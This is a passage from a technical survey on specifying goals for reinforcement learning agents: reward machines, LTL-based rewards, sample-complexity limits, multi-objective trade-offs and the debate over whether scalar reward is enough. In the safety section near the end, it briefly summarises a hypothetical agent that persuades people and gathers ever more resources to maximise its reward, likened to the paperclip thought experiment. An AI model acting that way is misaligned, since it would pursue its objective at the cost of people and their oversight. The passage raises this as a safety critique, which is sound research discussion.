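Pitis instead compares prospects, which consist of a starting state and a policy, so the designer evaluates everything that could still happen. But such preferences are hard to observe. An agent only chooses between prospects that begin in its current state, so we can't learn from its choices how it would compare prospects that begin in different states.

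## Training an agent to satisfy a temporal formula

The synthesis algorithms for the patrolling robot need a map. A robot without one has to learn from experience, and most learning algorithms need a numerical reward. The first two parts of R3, "visit A and B again and again", show what it takes to turn a formula into a reward:

$$\mathsf{GF}\,A \land \mathsf{GF}\,B.$$

Suppose a corridor connects the two rooms and the state records only the robot's position. A Markov reward on this state gives the robot no reason to turn left in the corridor on one occasion and right on the next, so the reward must also depend on where the robot has been.

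### Reward machines

A reward machine supplies this memory. As Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it, it is a finite state machine that specifies a reward function and shows the agent how that function works. It reads the atomic propositions that are true at each step, changes state accordingly and gives a reward. Two machine states are enough for the patrol:

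| Machine state | The robot reaches | New machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A next | Room A | B next | 0 |
| B next | Room B | A next | 1 |
| Either | Anywhere else | Unchanged | 0 |

The machine's state then becomes part of the agent's state. Three places and two machine states give six combinations, such as "in the corridor, B next". The reward over these combinations depends only on the current step, so it is Markov, and any standard algorithm can learn from it.

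A labelling function, separate from the machine, determines which positions count as room A or room B. The machine doesn't encode the building's layout, so it works in any building that has such a function.

The agent can also learn faster by using the machine's rules. Suppose it walks from the corridor into room B while the machine is in "A next", and receives no reward. Under the machine's rules, the same step would have earned a reward of 1 in "B next", so the agent can train on that case too. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning.

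### When more reward means a worse patrol

The machine gives a reward for every round, but the formula only requires that the rounds never stop. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) stress that how often the agent collects reward is irrelevant to such a goal.

Suppose the robot needs ten steps for a round. It also has a fast mode that needs only four, but switching it on has a 50% chance of jamming the wheels permanently. If they don't jam then, they never will. The normal mode earns an average reward of 0.1 per step. The fast mode earns 0.25 per step if the wheels don't jam and nothing if they do, so its expected average is 0.125. A robot that maximises long-run average reward therefore switches to the fast mode and satisfies the formula with probability 0.5 instead of 1.

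An early translation of LTL into rewards, *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014), has this flaw. It first turns the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. The automaton has one or more pairs of state sets (G, B) and accepts a run that, for at least one pair, visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. The agent receives a positive reward in G, a negative reward in B and 0 elsewhere. If there are several pairs, it learns one policy for each, and a graph algorithm then checks which policies satisfy the formula with probability 1.

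Sadigh and colleagues claimed that their method finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 whenever one exists, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. Hahn and colleagues showed that the method can fail. In the fast-mode example, G contains the completed rounds and B is empty, so increasing the penalty has no effect.

Hahn and colleagues' correction rewards the agent only once, for reaching a special target state, so the agent maximises its probability of getting there. Each time the robot completes a round, the run ends in the target state with a small probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise continues. A robot that patrols forever reaches the target with probability 1, however slow it is, while a robot in the fast mode reaches it with probability 0.5.

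The result is exact only as ζ approaches 1, because a robot that completes a few rounds and then breaks down may reach the target by luck. With ζ = 0.9, the chance of this within three rounds is 27%. The agent would then prefer a policy that always fails after three rounds to one that has a 20% chance of patrolling forever and an 80% chance of failing at once. With ζ = 0.99, the chance within three rounds is only 3%, so the agent correctly prefers the policy that may patrol forever. How close ζ must be to 1 depends on the environment. If the learning algorithm discounts, its discount factor must also be close to 1.

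The correction also needs a different automaton, because the Rabin condition involves states to avoid, which a single target can't represent. Deterministic Büchi automata have no such states, but they can't express some goals, such as FG A ("at some point, settle in room A for good"). Hahn and colleagues use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, in which all guesses come before the automaton starts accepting. For FG A, the only guess is that the robot has settled. The agent makes this guess as an extra action, and the automaton rejects the run if the robot leaves afterwards. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same kind of automaton because Rabin and general Büchi automata both cause difficulties in reinforcement learning.

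### Why no number of samples is enough

A designer would like to know how much experience the robot needs. In the usual guarantee, the designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. After N sampled steps, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which nobody knows in advance.

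*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula has such a guarantee, with N growing only polynomially, exactly when it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps H after which every run has either satisfied or violated it for good. "Visit both rooms within 100 steps" is finitary, but the patrol formula and R1, "never enter the stairwell", are not.

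The proof relies on a transition that is too rare to observe. In one example, a robot is in a hall with two buttons. Each press of the first button has a small probability p of letting the robot into a wing where it can patrol rooms A and B forever. Each press of the second has the same probability of dropping it into a cellar with no exit. Otherwise, nothing happens. A second building is identical except that the buttons are swapped. In either building, always pressing the button that can open the wing satisfies the formula with probability 1, instead of 0 for the other button.

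The robot learns nothing from N presses with probability (1 − p)^N. It then has to guess, and in at least one of the buildings its guess is bad at least half of the time. To keep the failure rate at δ or below, it needs

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For δ = 0.1, this is 161 presses if p is 1%, 1,609 if p is 0.1%, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. For any N the designer chooses, some p makes it too small. A simulator that lets the robot try any action in any state doesn't help, because the proof covers that case too. If the cellar is the stairwell, the same buildings show that R1 has no guarantee.

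Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms, including the two described above, in a small environment of this kind. They lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and counted how many samples each algorithm needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time. The number rose steeply as p fell.

Yang and colleagues list several workarounds. A designer who knows a lower bound on all the transition probabilities can calculate a sufficient N. An algorithm can report the best ε it has achieved, though this may be 1, in which case there is no guarantee. Or the designer can choose a finitary goal, such as completing ten rounds within 1,000 steps.

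### Objectives that settle gradually

The guarantee for discounted reward holds even in the hall with the buttons. Suppose opening the right door earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. If p is one in a million, the best policy has an expected return of about 0.00001, so choosing the wrong button lowers the return by almost nothing. If p is large, the robot soon learns what each button does.

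Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, generalise this argument to objectives that give each infinite run a score. They prove that every uniformly continuous objective of this kind can be learned with a number of samples fixed in advance, though here the number need not be polynomial. Uniform continuity means that, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the first 44 steps determine the discounted return to within 0.1.

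An LTL formula gives every run a score of 0 or 1. Two scores that differ by less than 1 are equal, so the objective is uniformly continuous only if the formula is finitary.

A second theorem takes computing time into account. If a program can read a run and calculate its score to any desired accuracy, a learner needs only a limited amount of computation and a limited number of samples. Each theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Yang and colleagues use these conditions to show that three existing objectives are learnable, including discounted reward machines and a discounted version of LTL.

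The discounted reward machine for the patrol therefore has the guarantee that the formula lacks. But it specifies a different goal, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the optimal policy still uses the fast mode that jams half of the time.

### Learning without traps

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent can learn many goals that aren't finitary, under restrictions on both the goals and the environments.

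The goals are absolute liveness properties. A run that satisfies such a property still satisfies it after any finite sequence of steps is added at the front. The patrol formula is an absolute liveness property because a bad start can't make a run violate it. The third part of R3, recharging after every warning, isn't one. A run without warnings or charging satisfies it, but adding one warning at the front violates it. The designer could instead require infinitely many charges if there are infinitely many warnings, but this would let the robot ignore the last warning, if there is a last one.

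The environment must be communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. The hall with the buttons isn't communicating, because nothing leads out of the cellar.

The agent gets a reward of 1 for each accepting transition of the automaton, such as one that completes a round, and maximises its average reward per step. The automaton can itself introduce traps. For "settle in room A for good or stay out of it for good", it has to take a branch for one of the two outcomes before it is clear which will happen, and it can't switch later. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton to its initial state. This is harmless for an absolute liveness property, because whatever happened before the last reset doesn't matter.

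Each reset needs a penalty c, or the agent could collect rewards forever by guessing, failing and resetting. If it resets once every 50 steps and earns 1 on each other step, its average reward is (49 + c)/50, which is negative only if c is below −49. A large enough penalty always exists, but how large it must be depends on the unknown environment.

With such a penalty, a standard algorithm called differential Q-learning converges to a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The algorithm estimates the average reward while it learns how much better or worse than average each action is. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

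This is compatible with the theorem about finitary formulas because convergence can take any number of steps. If the only way into room B is a door that opens once in a million attempts, the robot may need millions of steps to discover it, and this delay can't be predicted from the numbers of states and actions. The assumption about the environment also rules out the cellar, so a robot that presses the wrong button can come back and try the other.

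Assuming the building is finite and communicating, a robot that moves at random satisfies the patrol formula with probability 1, because it visits both rooms infinitely often without learning anything. FG A is a better test of learning, since a robot that moves at random keeps leaving room A.

Kazemi and colleagues first compared their method with Hahn and colleagues' method and a 2020 method that uses two discount factors. The agent was never returned to its starting state during training. They tried 200 random parameter settings per method and task, training for 10 million steps with each. On many tasks, no setting of the older methods produced a policy that satisfied the formula. Some settings of the new method succeeded with probability 1 on every task.

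They then let the older methods restart periodically and tuned all three by hand. The table gives the training times in seconds for five of the ten tasks.

| Task | States | Kazemi and colleagues, no restarts | Hahn and colleagues | 2020 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 16 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 25 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| frozenLarge | 64 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| doublegrid | 1,296 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
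| busyRingMC4 | 2,592 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The new method was the fastest on three of the ten tasks and tied on one, but it was the slowest on the two largest. Its main advantage is for robots that nobody can put back at the start. A reset penalty of 1 was enough on eight tasks, but another needed a penalty of 150.

The method can also maximise a second reward among the policies that satisfy the formula. Suppose the robot must visit room A infinitely often but earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends elsewhere. It can bring its average reward arbitrarily close to 1 by visiting less often, but to reach exactly 1 it must keep lengthening the gaps between visits, which requires unlimited memory. In a two-state test of this kind, the learned policy averaged 0.999.

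### Propositions that contain arithmetic

All these methods assume that a labelling function already exists. For a car park or a warehouse, someone has to write a program that decides when the robot is "at A". Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, let the designer put this definition into the formula. They use a version of LTLf whose atomic propositions can be first-order formulas about numbers, text or database entries. A warehouse robot's first subgoal could be

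$$(x-x_o)^2+(y-y_o)^2<r^2 \;\land\; \mathit{id}=\text{H123} \;\land\; \mathit{weight}<10,$$

which requires it to be near a particular object that weighs less than 10. At every step, a general-purpose solver for such formulas determines whether this is true.

The full logic is undecidable, so Olivieri and colleagues remove the operator that compares a variable's present value with its next one. This rules out goals such as "the weight never increases from one step to the next". In the remaining fragment, a program can replace each first-order part with a single proposition, leaving an ordinary LTLf formula that becomes an automaton and then a reward machine. The fragment adds no temporal patterns to LTLf, but it makes the meaning of each proposition explicit, and the designer can define a new task by changing the formula instead of writing code.

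The rewards are still rare, since the agent receives one only when it satisfies the formula. Olivieri and colleagues create extra training data by combining the counterfactual reasoning used with reward machines and the hindsight relabelling used in goal-conditioned learning. In one environment, a simulated car has to reach a series of points in a car park. Over 20 training runs per method, each technique helped on some tasks, but only the combination learned the hardest one.

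### Goals that require counting

Like any finite automaton, a reward machine can't check that a robot hands over exactly as many parcels as it collected, unless the number of parcels has a limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the reward machine with a monitor that can store values in variables. To check for "N times A, then N times B", the monitor counts up at every A and down at every B. Other extensions give the reward machine counters or, as in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a stack.

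In the main experiment, an agent moves around a grid with letters on it. The letter A shows a number N from 1 to 10, and the agent must then visit B, then C, and then visit D N times. With the new method, the agent learned the task for every N. Agents with counting automata failed when N was above 3, because the researchers had built those automata only for values up to 3. For N up to 3, the counting-automata version that also used counterfactual reasoning learned faster than the new method.

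Since N never exceeds 10, an ordinary reward machine with enough states could also express this task. The experiment shows that the monitor is more convenient, but doesn't test a goal that finite automata can't express. Donnelly and colleagues illustrate this convenience with a task in which the agent's next move depends on whether it has seen A at least M times. A reward machine for this task grows in proportion to M, while the monitor's specification stays the same length.

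A second experiment hid the monitor's state from the agent. The same move could then earn a reward on one occasion and a penalty on another, even when the agent's observations were identical. The agent failed to learn the task reliably in 1,000 episodes, even with N fixed at 1. However, if the agent is shown the monitor's state and counts are unlimited, it has infinitely many states, and the usual convergence proofs no longer apply.

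### Specifications that are too coarse

A formula can be correct and still give an agent too little guidance. Suppose a robot has to go to the east wing and then to the exit, but one room in the east wing has no way out. Entering that room completes the first stage and makes the second impossible. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that repairs such specifications. It works with SpectRL, a language for finite tasks that combines "reach this region while staying in that one" with "then" and "or".

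AutoSpec turns the specification into a graph in which each edge is one such stage. If the agent's success rate on an edge is too low, the program examines sampled runs and tries up to four kinds of change. Ambadkar and colleagues tested each kind in small environments designed to need it. These are the results for three of them, the first of which can change either the goal region or the safe region:

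| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | Keep only the part that successful runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path is dangerous | Forbid the area where runs failed | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long to learn at once | Add a waypoint halfway | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting points are hopeless | Start the stage only from promising ones | 40% | 80% |

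The fourth kind of change adds a detour through another region of the graph when the direct path is blocked.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the original, but the new specification may exclude some runs that the original accepts. The program does not always find a refinement that works, and they point out that no algorithm could always find one, because the problem is undecidable.

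In a building with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from almost 0% to about 60% when used with DiRL, a learning algorithm that explores one edge thoroughly before moving on. AutoSpec brought no improvement with LSTS, which spreads its attempts over all the edges. The agent never completed the later stages, so AutoSpec had no successful runs from which to work out a better specification. In randomly generated buildings, adding AutoSpec to DiRL raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60% and the average training time from 240 to 390 seconds.

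## Treasure against time: goals with several numerical criteria

A formula gives an agent a single goal, even if the formula has many parts. R7 requires the delivery robot to be fast and to use little energy, but moving faster uses more energy. Researchers often study such conflicts in Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world where a submarine starts in the top left corner and moves one cell at a time. A run ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures. Every step takes one unit of time, and the larger treasures are farther away.

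### The Pareto front

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The shortest route to a treasure therefore dominates every longer route to it. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates. With the original treasure values, which *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists, the front consists of the shortest routes to all ten treasures.

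| Steps | Treasure | Treasure − 6.83 × steps | Average treasure from mixing the two extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −18.5 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 3 | −31.2 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 5 | −42.8 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | −46.7 | 48.8 |
| 9 | 16 | −45.5 | 55.7 |
| 13 | 24 | −64.8 | 83.0 |
| 14 | 50 | −45.7 | 89.8 |
| 17 | 74 | −42.2 | 110.3 |
| 19 | 124 | −5.8 | 124 |

Scalarisation replaces several criteria by one number, most often a weighted sum. Here a weighted sum amounts to setting a price k per step, so that a route scores

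$$\text{treasure} - k \times \text{steps}.$$

With a time penalty of k, the nearest treasure scores 1 − k and the farthest 124 − 19k. They tie at k = 123/18, or about 6.83, where both score −5.8 and the other eight routes score −18.5 or less. Changing k affects the scores of longer routes more, so the farthest treasure scores highest at every lower k and the nearest at every higher k. No value of k makes any of the other eight routes the best choice.

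Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues pointed out limits of this kind in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008). In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (2014), Van Moffaert and Nowé trained agents with ten evenly spaced weightings. After about 200 training runs, every agent went to either the nearest or the farthest treasure. The calculation above predicts that eight of the ten weightings favour the farthest.

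On a plot of treasure against steps, the front bends upward. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) calls this shape convex, while Van Moffaert and Nowé call it non-convex because the region below the curve is not a convex set.

Many experiments avoid the problem by changing the treasures' values. In one common version, they range from 0.7 to 23.7. The first two extra steps add 7.5 to the treasure and the last two add only 1.3, so every treasure is best, or tied for best, for some weighting of treasure against time. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a redesigned map on which each treasure is best for about 10% of weightings. A convex map is also the default in the Farama Foundation's *Deep Sea Treasure*, a maintained implementation. An algorithm that succeeds on these maps may still fail on the original one.

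### Learning the whole front

Van Moffaert and Nowé's own algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, found all ten routes. Instead of the single number that ordinary Q-learning stores for each action in each state, it stores a set of vectors, one for each undominated combination of treasure and time that the agent can still reach after that action.

Someone then has to choose a vector, and the agent has to stick to it. If the choice is "50 treasure in 14 steps", the agent takes an action whose set contains that vector. After one step, the target becomes "50 treasure in 13 steps", and the agent looks for an action that matches it.

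Choosing any undominated action at each step can produce a dominated plan. Suppose the delivery robot has an express mode that saves one minute on the first leg of a trip but uses 10 extra units of energy, and saves five minutes on the second leg but uses 5 extra units. Within each leg, neither mode dominates the other. But using express mode only on the first leg is slower and uses more energy than using it only on the second.

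The sets can also grow very large. Van Moffaert and Nowé designed the algorithm mainly for tasks that end and have finitely many Pareto-optimal policies.

### Randomising between the extremes

If the submarine may choose its route at random, the eight middle routes are no longer on the front. It only has to make one random choice, in the starting cell. If it heads for the farthest treasure with probability 13/18 and otherwise for the nearest, it needs 14 steps on average, as many as the route to the treasure worth 50, but collects 89.8 on average. The last column of the table gives the corresponding figure for every route.

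*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* accordingly states that a weighted sum can't find deterministic policies in the concave parts of the front. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient* notes that people who deploy trained agents often prefer deterministic policies, because random behaviour is unpredictable and makes quality assurance harder.

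Randomising also doesn't help someone who cares about the result of each run. If the submarine has air for 14 steps, then under the mixture it runs out 72% of the time and brings home a treasure worth 1 the rest of the time.

### Combining criteria inside or outside the average

The example with limited air depends on when one combines the criteria. Let G be the vector of totals from one run, and let u be a function that turns such a vector into a single number. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, distinguish two objectives:

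$$\mathbb{E}[u(G)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad u(\mathbb{E}[G]).$$

The first applies u to each run and then averages the results. The second averages each criterion over the runs and then applies u. If u is a weighted sum, the two are equal.

Suppose u is the value of the treasure if the submarine takes at most 14 steps, and 0 otherwise. The fixed route to the treasure worth 50 scores 50 whether we apply u to each run or to the averages over runs. The mixture averages 14 steps and 89.8 treasure, so it scores 89.8 if we apply u to the averages. If we apply u to each run and then average the results, it scores only 0.28, because only the runs that end at the nearest treasure finish within 14 steps.

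Cassimon and colleagues recommend averaging first for traffic lights, because a policy controls them repeatedly and should work well overall. They recommend applying u first when searching for a neural network design, because someone runs the search only once. Similarly, R7's 5% limit could apply to the average or to each shift.

### Four rules

Let J₁, …, Jₖ be a policy's expected returns on k criteria. Skalse and Abate use four rules for ranking policies as examples:

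- Strict priority, also called lexicographic order, compares J₁ first and uses J₂ only to break ties in J₁, J₃ only to break the remaining ties, and so on.
- Best worst case ranks policies by the smallest of J₁, …, Jₖ.
- Thresholds met counts how many of the conditions Jᵢ ≥ cᵢ a policy satisfies.
- Constrained maximisation puts every policy with J₁ ≥ c above every policy without. Among those that meet the bound it prefers a higher J₂, and among the rest a higher J₁.

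Applied to the ten fixed routes, the rules give different answers:

| Rule | Criteria | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Time, then treasure | 1 in 1 step |
| Strict priority | Treasure, then time | 124 in 19 steps |
| Best worst case | Treasure; steps left out of 20 | 16 in 9 steps |
| Thresholds met | Treasure of at least 20; at most 14 steps | 24 in 13 steps or 50 in 14 steps |
| Constrained maximisation | Most treasure in at most 14 steps | 50 in 14 steps |

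The last three rules choose routes that no weighted sum can select.

### When a single reward reproduces the rule

Skalse and Abate prove that this failure is general. Take any rule that ranks all policies, including random ones, by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ. If some Markov reward produces the same policy ordering in a given environment, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards,

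$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,R_i(s,a).$$

The proof uses the discounted visit counts ρ, which the algorithm for finding reward functions also uses to compute returns. Every expected return is a linear function of ρ. The rule depends only on J₁, …, Jₖ, so the single reward must give equal returns to any two policies that agree on all of these. A linear function that stays constant whenever k other linear functions do is a weighted sum of those functions, possibly plus a constant. Most of the proof shows that the policies cover enough values of ρ for this argument to hold.

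The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. Suppose each member of a group has a utility function, and so does the group. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, the criteria take the place of the members. Their version needs a new proof because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and all possible lotteries over them. An environment can have infinitely many runs, and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those runs.

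For the four rules, a Markov reward is enough only in degenerate cases:

| Rule | A Markov reward suffices if |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | Every criterion is constant or ranks policies in the same or exactly the opposite order as the first non-constant one |
| Best worst case | One criterion is never higher than any other |
| Thresholds met | No policy meets a threshold that another policy misses |
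| Constrained maximisation | The criteria rank policies identically, no policy exceeds the bound, or every policy meets it |

In these cases the rule usually reduces to a single criterion. The entry for best worst case leaves out one possibility, which occurs, for example, when J₂ is always twice J₁. Ranking by the smaller of the two then gives the same order as ranking by J₁, even though J₂ is smaller when both are negative.

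The theorem concerns the ordering of all policies. A designer who wants only the route to the treasure worth 50 can reward each step along that route, but has to find the route first.

### R7 as a constrained problem

R7 sets a limit on late deliveries and leaves two criteria to minimise:

$$\min\;\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\text{time}],\;\mathbb{E}[\text{energy}]\bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{late}] \le 0.05\;\mathbb{E}[\text{deliveries}],$$

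where the expectations cover one shift. A Markov reward can express the left-hand side of the limit if the state records whether each parcel is late. The robot gets 0.05 for each punctual delivery and −0.95 for each late one, and the expected total must be at least 0.

Since the manager hasn't said how much energy a saved minute is worth, the solution is a Pareto front of time and energy among the policies that respect the limit. The manager can look at this front before choosing a point on it. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues base their case for multi-objective methods on this kind of situation in *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*. They accept that the user's utility is a single number, but argue that writing it down before the agent learns may be impossible or undesirable.

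Even if energy is the only thing to minimise, no penalty for lateness can replace the limit. Suppose the robot has a slow mode that uses 5 units of energy per delivery and is late 8% of the time, and a fast mode that uses 9 units and is late 2% of the time. Using each mode for half of the deliveries meets the limit with the least energy, averaging 7 units per delivery with 5% late.

If the penalty for each percentage point of lateness is less than 2/3 of a unit of energy, the robot always uses the slow mode and breaks the limit. Above 2/3, it always uses the fast mode and wastes energy. At exactly 2/3, all mixtures of the two modes score the same, including always using the slow mode.

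### A sure 5 or a gamble on 11

Attitudes to risk cause a similar difficulty even when there is only one criterion. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but many people would take the sure 5. Economists model this preference with a concave utility function, in which each additional unit is worth less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the return, the sure option has an expected utility of 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

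If the agent receives the whole amount in one step, the designer can replace rewards of 5, 11 or 0 with their square roots, 2.24, 3.32 or 0. This doesn't work when rewards accumulate. An agent that collects 4 and then 5 more has a total of 9, and √9 = 3. The 4 added 2 to the square root and the 5 added 1. If the 5 had come first, it would have added 2.24. A Markov reward can't reflect this difference unless the state records how much the agent has already collected.

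Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable infinite runs identically, then one return equals the other times a positive constant, plus another constant. This rules out the usual risk-averse utilities (exponential, logarithmic, quadratic, and powers such as the square root). Skalse and Abate leave open whether the result requires a discount factor of at least 0.5.

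The theorem covers runs that may be impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so a designer can tell the past from the state and transform the returns freely. Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the resulting reward would produce different behaviour in other environments.

### Strict priority has no utility function

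For goals such as maximising the worst case, meeting thresholds or maximising under constraints, some function gives better policies higher numbers, though a Markov reward usually cannot produce it. No function can rank policies this way if the goal sets a strict priority among continuous quantities. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic argument in 1954.

Suppose options are ranked by safety, with speed used only to break ties, and both can take any value from 0 to 1. Assume a utility function U represents this order. For every safety level x, the option (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so there is a fraction between U(x, 0) and U(x, 1). For a higher safety level y, even the slowest option (y, 0) is better than (x, 1), so the gap between U(y, 0) and U(y, 1) lies above the gap for x. Each safety level therefore has a different fraction. But there are uncountably many safety levels and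 only countably many fractions, so U can't exist.

The problem disappears when there are finitely many options, because the smallest non-zero difference in safety is then a positive number, and a large enough weight on safety makes that difference outweigh any difference in speed. Rounding safety to the nearest percentage point also works, but two policies on either side of a rounding boundary then count as different even if their safety is almost equal.

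### Is scalar reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single numerical reward can account for intelligence and all its associated abilities, including perception, language and social intelligence. In their view, this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as specialised solutions that usually don't generalise.

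In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse the last point, noting that a single reward is a vector of length one. An agent built for vectors can therefore handle single rewards, but one built for single rewards can't handle longer vectors. They also point out that weighted sums miss parts of the Pareto front and that no single number represents strict priority. They argue that an agent that observes each criterion separately can learn policies for many weightings at once. If its user's priorities change, it can switch policies almost immediately, whereas an agent that has seen only the total has to learn again.

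A second argument comes from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals pursue food, water, safety and company. Vamplew and colleagues cite evidence that the brain may compare these on a common scale, but with weights that vary with circumstances, so that food counts for more when an animal is hungry. This alone doesn't refute the scalar view, because a single reward can depend on a state that includes hunger. Their example of pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait, is harder to fit into that view. If the two have different discount factors, their sum can require a reward that depends on history, as in the work-and-play example.

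The third argument concerns safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a reward for every round pebble it collects and learns to use tools, persuade people and found a company to collect more. They present this as a way for general intelligence to emerge. Vamplew and colleagues think it resembles the thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent uses up all resources to make paperclips. They would prefer an agent that can report its trade-offs so that people can review and adjust them.

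In one example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A system that tracks animal safety and production separately could notice that it has never had to trade one against the other, and then shut down or ask a person what to do. The system must also recognise its own uncertainty, and having separate criteria doesn't guarantee that it will.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Silver and colleagues claim that a simple reward in a rich environment can produce intelligent behaviour, and a reward can do that even if it can't express strict priority. Vamplew and colleagues agree about some abilities, such as imitation and acquiring knowledge. They also concede that an agent with a single reward might develop internal goals, as animals did, but they think designing several criteria explicitly is more practical.

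Later mathematical results support Vamplew and colleagues on what a designer can express. Skalse and Abate's theorems contradict the claim that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, at least if the reward is Markov and the state doesn't record past earnings. However, their theorems concern a fixed reward. Tom Zahavy and colleagues showed in 2021 that an agent can optimise many non-linear objectives, including constrained ones, if a second algorithm keeps changing its reward during training. The agent maximises an ordinary reward at each moment, but the rule for changing that reward specifies the goal.

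### Several formulas, each with a probability

Numerical criteria can also be the probabilities of satisfying temporal formulas. Suppose the robot can deliver a parcel by either of two routes. The ramp always leads to a delivery, but in 4% of runs the robot also slips into the stairwell. On the long corridor it never slips, but in 30% of runs its battery dies before the delivery. The manager requires

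$$P(\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{delivered}) \ge 0.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{stairwell}) \ge 0.97.$$

Neither route meets both requirements on its own. If the robot takes the ramp with probability 0.7, it meets both, delivering in 91% of runs and avoiding the stairwell in 97.2%.

Kousha Etessami, Marta Kwiatkowska, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 2007 how to solve such problems for any MDP and any list of LTL or other omega-regular properties. Their method turns each formula into an automaton and combines all the automata with the MDP, as in synthesis. Whether a run satisfies a formula then depends on which group of states it eventually stays in.

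Solving a linear program then gives a suitable policy, if one exists. Its unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state before it settles in such a group. Its linear constraints require the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it, and each formula's probability to reach its bound.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP, but long formulas can again produce very large automata. The policy may need both memory and randomness. The same approach can approximate the Pareto front of the probabilities, so the manager can see how much safety they would give up for an extra percentage point of deliveries.

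### Vector rewards with lower bounds

Bounds also help express the two-state task that no single Markov reward can, in which the agent must take a different action in each state. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives the agent two rewards and a lower bound on each return. A policy is acceptable if it meets both bounds, and doesn't have to maximise anything.

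In Miura's solution, action 1 gives a reward of (0, 0) and action 2 gives (1, −1). The lower bounds are 2 and −8, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Actions in the left and right states | First return (at least 2) | Second return (at least −8) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 and 2 | 4.7 | −4.7 | Yes |
| 2 and 1 | 5.3 | −5.3 | Yes |
| 2 and 2 | 10 | −10 | No |

The first bound requires the agent to take action 2 often enough, and the second prevents it from taking action 2 too often.

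Miura proves that suitable rewards and bounds exist exactly when no unacceptable policy has the same visit counts ρ as a mixture of acceptable ones. One reward per unacceptable policy is then always enough, and fewer are often enough. If all listed policies are deterministic, the condition fails only when an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical visit counts, as in the example with the state the agent never reaches. A single reward with a single bound is enough exactly when no mixture of acceptable policies has the same visit counts as a mixture of unacceptable ones.

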